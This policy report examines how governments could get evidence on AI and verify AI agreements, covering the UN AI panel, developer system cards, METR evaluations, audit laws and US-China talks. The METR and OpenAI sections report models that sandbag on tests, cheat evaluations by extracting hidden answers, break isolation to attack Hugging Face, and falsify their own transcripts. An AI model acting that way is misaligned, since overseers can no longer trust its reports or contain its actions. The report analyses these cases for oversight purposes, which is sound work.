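### Selecting the members

The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Under the resolution, no more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may be UN employees. The Secretary-General was asked to choose candidates for their expertise, taking into account the balance between regions, between men and women, and between richer and poorer countries.

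More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in the autumn of 2025, and about one in 65 was appointed. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the candidates. He then recommended a single list of 40 names to the Assembly.

The UN General Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but the appointments were more contentious. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list of appointees by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The remaining 72 of the 193 member states recorded no position. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote, according to the United Nations.

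The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" by the UN, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*. Supporters can reply that the panel's members are independent and that the UN has no right to review or approve their findings. This addresses concerns about political interference, but not the American objection that the UN should not be doing this work at all.

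The United States, China and Germany each have two members on the list, the most that any country may have. Whatever the US government thinks of the panel, its American and Chinese scientists have to argue over the same text. Writing the 2025 reports on verification did not require this.

Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures updated. This matters because some members come from the private sector. However, the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures and sets no penalty for concealing an interest. Diplomats working on the Biological Weapons Convention have failed to agree on the same point for their science body.

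### What the panel found

The United Nations panel first met in March 2026 and published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. The panel's main conclusion is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be very hard for AI, the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On a test of doctoral-level science, the best score rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95 per cent.

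The panel also explained why such scores are an uncertain guide. A model may have memorised the answers during training, and many tests are now too easy to distinguish between very capable models. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and may deliberately do worse on tests for dangerous abilities. An agreement that relied on such tests would face the same problem.

The findings on who controls AI are more useful for designing a monitoring system. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. Companies produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025. At several steps in the chip supply chain, one firm has at least 80 per cent of the world market.

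The panel stressed that the benefits of AI depend on how people use it. It described an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on mathematics practice problems than those without AI, and students with a tutoring system that gave guided hints did 127 per cent better. But when researchers later tested what the students had learned, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse.

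### How it stated disagreement

According to the panel's disclaimer, the text reflects a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "not unanimous". Unlike the seismologists of the Group of Scientific Experts, they attached no separate views. They also didn't grade their findings by confidence, as the IPCC does when it uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66 per cent. A government therefore can't tell how many members had doubts about a given sentence.

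The panel reported disagreement among researchers. Forecasts of AI's economic effects range from a productivity gain of under one per cent over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages collapse. One American study found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by about 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel also listed seven areas where it could not draw confident conclusions, including whether AI will help people outside governments to make biological weapons and whether rules on AI work in practice.

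The panel was less consistent about why experts disagree, which is useful for governments to know. In a footnote to its report, it concludes from a survey of forecasters that they differ mainly over how labour markets will absorb AI, rather than over how fast AI will advance. At the launch, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and co-chair of the panel, said that economists typically differ because they have different pictures of where AI is going, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. Better forecasts of AI capabilities would settle much of the argument if Bengio is right, but rather little of it if the footnote is right.

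His co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, told reporters that the findings were "the minimum we all agree on", because 40 people from different backgrounds move towards the centre when they have to agree. This is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer, because if members did not have to endorse every point, some points may go further than some members would.

### Where the panel came close to prescribing

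At the same launch, a reporter asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should examine new models before their release. Both co-chairs declined to answer because making recommendations was not their job. Bengio argued that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. He said the panel's work would become "very politicized" if it recommended policies.

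The panel did not keep strictly to this rule in its report. It wrote that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, and that the "most urgent governance shift required" was from moderating content to regulating the design of the systems that spread it. It also called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. Each of these statements recommends something, at least mildly, even if many people would agree with it. The first might have been a finding if the panel had described what such incentives had achieved and left governments to decide whether they wanted them.

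The panel's support for a UN platform is also awkward because a government that already thinks the UN is overreaching will notice a UN panel suggesting more work for the UN. Nine staff from UN agencies and departments served as rapporteurs, and the UN's digital office coordinates the secretariat. However, the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work, and those who helped with drafting answered to the panel on content. There is no evidence that UN staff wrote the sentence supporting the platform.

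The panel's funding could raise similar doubts. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources and invited governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy, have contributed. The resolution requires contributions to be public, a stricter rule than it sets for members' interests.

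Other critics think the panel should recommend more. An AFP reporter pointed out that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate science without persuading governments to do enough. Bengio replied that the Dialogue has the political mandate, and that scientists remain free to campaign outside the panel, as he and Ressa do. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it makes the panel's influence depend on a forum that meets for two days a year. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, drew the political conclusion himself, telling governments "do not wait". He then left before the co-chairs spoke, out of respect for the panel's independence.

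### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the other assessment. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), with Yoshua Bengio again as the single chair. The British government's technology department publishes it.

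Governments take part through an advisory panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated one representative. The representatives commented on drafts, but the independent experts, led by the chair, had "full discretion" over the content. Governments do not approve the text line by line, so none can veto a finding. Nominating a representative also does not mean endorsing the findings, so a government can disown them more easily than it could an IPCC summary.

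The writers mostly describe where the evidence is uncertain and what researchers disagree about, and they do not recommend policies. They have no formal system for dissenting opinions. In his foreword to the first full edition, Bengio acknowledged that the contributors still disagreed on questions large and small. With more than 100 contributors and no vote, he has considerable influence as chair over how such disagreements appear. That influence matters more because he is one of the best-known scientists warning about the dangers of advanced AI.

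The UN panel drew several of its main points from the 2026 edition. One is that AI continues to advance, partly because developers let models use more computing power when working out an answer. Another is that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad earlier than many experts had predicted. A third is the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may act too late if they wait for solid evidence but may choose the wrong measures if they act sooner.

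The same man leads or co-leads both bodies, and one cites the other, so governments should not count their agreement as two independent findings. The UN panel still adds something, because 40 people from 37 countries, many of whom do not work on AI safety, endorsed much the same account.

| | Who takes part | Who settles the text | How often it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR | Scientists sent by 31 states | The national delegations | Large studies take several years |
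| IPCC | Hundreds of scientists, many nominated by governments | Authors write the chapters; governments approve the summary line by line | Full assessments take five to nine years |
| UN AI panel | 40 people appointed by the General Assembly | The members, by broad consensus | Every year, with briefs in between |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts | The experts, led by the chair, with advice from governments' nominees | About once a year, with shorter updates |

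### Speed and dependence on companies

Critics of the climate-panel model say that AI changes too fast for it, because a report that took seven years would describe systems nobody used any more. Even a yearly report dates quickly. Ressa admitted that the panel's figures, which ran to May, already felt old on 1 July. Some were much older, including those comparing AI agents with human researchers on engineering tasks. For that comparison, the panel had to use published results that newer models had surpassed, so it told readers to treat them as minimum estimates.

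Both bodies have tried to report faster. In October 2025, the Safety Report began publishing "key updates" between editions, and the UN panel plans briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment. The panel's next annual report is due for the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

But working quickly has drawbacks. Ressa said that the panel wrote its preliminary report in about six weeks, and it left wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards. The haste shows in some inconsistencies. The executive summary puts the share of jobs in 2018 that were new since 1945 at over 60 per cent, while a later chapter puts it at roughly 60 per cent, since 1940 and for the United States alone. The difference is harmless, but in a report on whether states could detect cheating, a similar error in a detection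 rate could affect a government's decision.

The panel frankly described a harder problem, which is dependence on company data. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel had no privileged access either. For example, it reported that a health assistant directed patients to the right care with 93 per cent accuracy, against 85 per cent for a comparable foreign product. The source is a trade-press article about an assistant from Sber Health, a Russian company that the panel's text does not name.

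The co-chairs answered that governments should pay for independent research and give outside evaluators access to AI systems. Both measures would help, but neither body can bring them about. The seismologists had less trouble getting data, because anyone with a good instrument could record an earthquake, whereas a company can keep its most capable model to itself.

### What they say about verifying agreements

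The UN panel defined AI verification as checking whether AI systems function as intended, and called this an open challenge. In the same passage, it cited the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief on AI deception rather than the Board's 2025 brief on verification. The panel did not assess whether one state could detect that another had broken an agreement. None of the briefs it has announced is on that subject, although it said it was ready to take on new tasks from member states.

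The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report briefly addressed verification. It noted that hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in or attached to chips that attest to how the chips are used, might one day help to verify agreements across borders, but that reliable ones did not yet exist. More detailed research on verification later that year reached much the same view.

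Either body could probably review the published evidence on a question such as the size of the smallest data centre that satellites can detect. Designing and testing a monitoring system, as the seismologists did, would require a different mandate. The UN panel would also need the Assembly to lift or relax the military exclusion, which would be difficult because diplomats strengthened it twice in a single summer.

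## AI developers, outside evaluators and auditors as sources of evidence

The two scientific panels get most of their information about particular AI systems from the companies that built them. A few outside evaluators and government institutes also test models, usually with the developer's permission, and an Illinois law will bring in professional auditors from 2028. These groups differ in who appoints and pays them, what they may inspect, how freely they can publish, and who acts on their findings.

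### Developers as judges of their own models

Developers usually release a model with a system card, their own report on what the model can do and what risks it poses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, describes tests the company ran before release. Some fall under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for assessing dangerous models and deciding what precautions to take. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model. It also found no new worrying signs about the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended.

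Anthropic set the standard, ran the tests, interpreted the results and released the model, as it had done two months earlier. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports the company's own tests on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment, followed by its own "overall conclusion". The company that wants to sell the model thus decides whether the evidence is good enough to release it, whereas in arms control governments decide whether the evidence is good enough to accept a treaty.

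Both cards reach their conclusions partly by comparing the new model with an earlier one. This is a sensible way to save work if the earlier assessment was right, but any mistake in it carries over to the new one. The July card relied on Anthropic's view that Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk". In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic revised its risk rating because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

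The revision counts in Anthropic's favour, because no outsider forced the company to make it. Anthropic also reported that the two September models had the strongest cyber capabilities of any it had released, which is unlikely to reassure the public. A developer can examine things that nobody else sees, such as its training runs and how its own staff use a model before release. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a risk report that goes beyond the cards' focus on what each model can do. But readers of these documents can't tell which tests the company chose not to run, or how close it came to a different conclusion.

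The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes briefs and technical reports on how companies can test models and manage severe risks. These could help a panel understand common practice, but they cover methods, so a government that wants to know about a particular model has to consult the developer's model card.

### Three time horizons for one model

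METR (2026), an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. Its best-known measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR defines the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It gives the model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results, of roughly this form:

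*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

*P*(*t*) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which the chance is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a method the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

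| How METR scored cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks of about the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the evaluator discards those four tasks, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is therefore below the length of these tasks under the first rule, equal to it under the second and above it under the third.

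None of the rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving it out removes most of the evidence about long tasks, which is why the upper limit is so high, at 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It also thought that the wording of instructions could affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator using the same tasks might get different results.

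The scoring rule would matter a great deal if governments wrote a capability limit into an agreement. If they banned models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be within the limit under METR's usual rule but over it under the other two. Governments would have to agree on the rule before anyone ran the test.

METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement that OpenAI sets in its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had given it.

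### What METR could see and publish

OpenAI let METR see much more than an outsider testing the public product would have seen. METR had early access to the final model and to a version OpenAI called "railfree", which apparently lacked some of the usual safeguards. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning the model writes before answering. OpenAI answered a questionnaire and shared information about incidents during its internal use of the model.

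In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it reported that it did not change its conclusions or tone after their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

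METR found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because the model cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents, which the company reported. METR reasoned that the same monitoring would probably also catch worse behaviour, such as a model systematically seeking power. METR would be more worried if a later model appeared to behave much better, because that model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

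A sceptic could object, with some justification, that METR would then find reasons for concern whatever the test showed, since a clean result proves little if the model can recognise the test. A seismologist would have the same doubt about a network that stopped reporting earthquakes, and would settle it by checking the instruments. METR argued that the equivalent check for AI requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which evaluators do not get from testing a finished model before release.

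### Six days at OpenAI

METR got some of that access after AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked rather than at stealing the answers.

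OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It invited the researchers back once to clarify questions about the data and again to give them a more complete set of transcripts. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, each a full record of one agent's actions and reasoning. These were so long that the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, though they described those agents as often unreliable.

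They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. This complicates verifying an agreement from a developer's records, because a state could keep its logs honestly and still give inspectors a false account if the systems under investigation had altered them.

Some tasks in the evaluation, a benchmark called ExploitGym, turned out to be unintentionally impossible. Anthropic reports results on the same benchmark in its September card. Broken tasks affect every model that attempts them, so comparisons between models may still be useful, but individual scores are harder to interpret. The investigators discovered how these tasks affected the agents' behaviour by reading the transcripts, and a panel with only the published scores could not have discovered this.

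OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The researchers were not asked to examine earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation or its planned remedies. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine the root causes of such incidents as well, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's countermeasures would work. Much of this was outside the researchers' scope, and they spent their six days at OpenAI mostly on what had happened. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

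The American seismologists near Semipalatinsk had a similar problem in 1987, when their hosts made them switch off their instruments during nuclear tests. OpenAI gave the investigators more access by letting them study the attack itself, but it too decided what they could observe.

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It let them publish at most 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, though their private report to the company contained more than 100. The published report begins with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the investigators' conclusions, except where they noted it.

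Wijk and colleagues also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of their decisions on drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. This unusually frank admission shows that investigators who refuse a company's money are still not fully independent of it, because they need its permission to return, whereas air accident investigators do not need an invitation from the airline.

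### The British institute and the American block

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body set up in 2023 that does not need funding from companies. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated report from October 2026, it is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful AI models. But it depends on companies for access to the models, and in September it lost early access to several of them.

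Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first, although it had given similar organisations in the United States access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that nobody outside the United States had been given access. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

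On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico's sources said the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's early access to Astra suggests that the policy had not always kept AISI out. The Americans may have finished testing Astra first, in which case that access did not contradict the policy.

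Since June, the American government had been asking developers to give it early access to models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that President Trump's order asked for a month's access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The administration then kept the framework for these reviews confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish it. While the framework is secret, other governments cannot tell what the reviewers looked for when they hear that Washington has approved a model.

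The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US government had withdrawn its request that AI developers not share new models with AISI, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that the institute would be able to test the latest models before release. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

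AISI publishes some of its findings and keeps others confidential. It is not a regulator, so if it has concerns about a model, the developer decides whether to delay or change it. British ministers can act on what AISI learns about threats to government systems, and Narayan planned to have departments look for weaknesses before attackers did. Testing is less useful to both developers and ministers if it happens after a model's release.

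### Auditors and what they will check

An evaluator tests a model, while an auditor mainly checks whether a company is following its own procedures and the law. The companies' latest promises include both evaluation and auditing. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could in principle watch how a model changes during training, which METR could not do in June. How much the public learned would still depend on what the evaluators were free to publish.

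Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". The internal team and the auditor or evaluator will both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure that any problems are fixed.

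Because a company decides what its controls are intended to do, an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control was working "as intended". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, though the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Until they do, clean reports on different companies will be hard to compare. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

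Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the audits apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations.

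These developers must publish a framework that defines thresholds for catastrophic risk and explains how they will respond. Every year they must hire an independent auditor with suitable expertise and none of the specified conflicts of interest. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, examines the developer's internal controls and identifies any material departures from the Act. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill also sets rules on access and on keeping audit records.

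Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026). A $1 million fine is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, so bad publicity may worry developers more.

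Because developers define their own risk thresholds, an audit can show that a company followed its framework without showing that the framework was strict enough. The law still gives officials a report from someone outside the company. The law firm Cooley warns developers that such a report may become a roadmap for regulators or evidence in court, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the audit. Cooley offers to help companies through audits, but its advice suggests that some developers will think carefully about what they show an auditor.

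CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises a California law under which a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These organisations will identify the measures and methods they use in their assessments, so companies will not have sole control over how AI risks are measured. The agency will convene working groups on standards, and both it and the organisations will report to the legislature. The bill's author describes the framework as voluntary in a press release, Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

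The companion law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register with the state before they offer or carry out covered audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if a financial or business interest would impair their judgement. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. Auditors give their reports to the companies they audit.

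| Text | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | Signed on 29 September; voluntary |
| California SB 813 | The state must set up a system for designating independent verification organisations | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the agency has until 1 January 2028 to act |
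| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register and meet standards of independence | Enacted; registration starts by 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers must have an independent audit every year | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |

The first Illinois audits may happen a year before California's register of auditors opens. For now, the public has far more evidence from developers and the evaluators they invite than from legally required audits.

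### What each can tell governments

| | Who appoints them | Who pays | What they may inspect | Freedom to publish | Who acts on the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | The developer | The developer | Potentially everything | The developer decides | The developer |
| METR | METR chooses its staff; the developer invites them | No payment from the developer, but free computing credits | Models and records that the developer shares | Limited by the developer's right to review or redact | The developer |
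| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | The British government | Models that developers share | Publishes some findings | The developer, and British ministers for their own systems |
| Auditors under the accord | Each company | Probably the company | Whether its controls work as intended | Reports to a board committee | The company's board |
| Auditors in Illinois | The developer, under rules set by the state | The developer | Compliance with the Act, including internal controls | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted version | The state attorney general, if there is a violation |

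Evaluators and auditors can establish facts about real systems that a treaty panel normally could not. A panel might conclude that inspectors could check a developer's logs, but the investigators at OpenAI learned that agents had falsified some logs. Evaluators can also work quickly. METR and Redwood published their findings about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, while the seismologists in Geneva had not finished the detailed report on their first trial after fifteen months.

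These bodies start with a company or model they already know about. None is responsible for finding an AI project that a government is hiding, although the studies of treaty verification found that hidden chips could be the weakest point of any agreement. The Illinois law also covers only very large training runs. A run of 5 × 10^25 operations would fall below its threshold but would be fifty times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

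A rival government would also have reason to distrust their findings. Chinese officials are unlikely to accept an assurance from an auditor that OpenAI hired, and American officials would be just as wary of a Chinese developer's auditor. A treaty panel with experts from both countries could agree in advance on how to score a test, what records inspectors need and how often a method would miss a violation or raise a false alarm. The panel could use the evaluators' results as data. For example, the share of transcripts that agents had falsified is one of the few real measurements of how far inspectors can trust an AI developer's logs, though it comes from a single incident at one company.

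## Whether governments have asked for an expert group on AI verification

By the end of November 2026, neither the United States nor China had announced an expert group to study how states could verify an agreement on AI. No other government or group of governments appears to have set one up, although one could have commissioned a secret study. The UN Scientific Advisory Board covered the subject in a 2025 brief, but the Board advises the Secretary-General and was not working for governments preparing a treaty.

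The United States and China matter most because together they have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. In 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents. Several researchers want joint technical work to follow, but they disagree about how ambitious it should be.

### Why the 2024 talks in Geneva stalled

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the discussion drifted from the risks of AI to politics and trade. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame mismatched delegations for the drift. The Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese sent political and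 foreign policy officials.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is more critical of the Americans. It describes the Geneva channel as the work of generalist diplomats and White House security staff from outside the institutions that can test advanced models, and gives this as the main reason the channel lapsed when the US administration changed. The two descriptions are largely compatible, since a White House technology adviser may know the policy well without having tested a model.

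Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each already intended to follow the policy. Neither therefore had much need to verify the other's compliance.

Asia Society argues that the United States and China still have an "expertise-authority gap". The US government's testing expertise is mainly in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which cannot stop a company from releasing a model. In June 2026, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. In China, several ministries and security agencies have a stake in AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate frontier models. Neither government therefore has an obvious agency from which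 to appoint experts to a joint group.

### From the Beijing summit to the incident channel

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected a protocol on best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent also claimed that China wanted to talk because America was ahead. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue. The newsletter aisafetychina noted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that the Chinese announcement gave no details of what the dialogue would cover.

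The dialogue was slow to start. Bessent had said talks could begin within four to eight weeks. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the two sides would meet shortly before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. After that visit, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

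The September summit did produce an agreement to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI, which both governments announced on 26 September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plans on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

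Shi and Liu (2026) covered the same speech for Xinhua, China's official news agency, in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*. They reported that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but did not mention testing or the alert channel. Their article was a short account of a gala dinner, so the omission does not show that China objects to either. But the evidence for the detailed commitment on testing is an American statement of what Washington expects.

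Even if both governments carry out everything Bessent described, they will not have a verification system. Under an alert channel, each government decides which of its own incidents to report. The channel could help prevent a panic after an accident, but a government secretly breaking an agreement would have no reason to use it.

### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" against the safety risks of AI and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

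Xi had gone into more detail in September. Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) reports that he told Trump the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other. He proposed that they keep exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits and work together to prevent its misuse.

When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him going further in Shenzhen, where he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He called it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and added, "we have to watch it. We have to be careful."

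The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) rightly contrasts the two leaders, but Xi spoke to Trump about coordination between their governments, which need not involve a global regulator. China has separately proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Trump has rejected international rules but accepted an exchange of information with China. A technical group with no regulatory powers could fit both positions. Trump might still resist one that studied how to verify limits on AI, since he has rejected the limits themselves.

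The clearest claim about human control came from Bessent, after the meeting. In a television interview on 20 November, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. Xi's published remark was broader and did not mention the military, so it could equally refer to a civilian system that escapes its operators.

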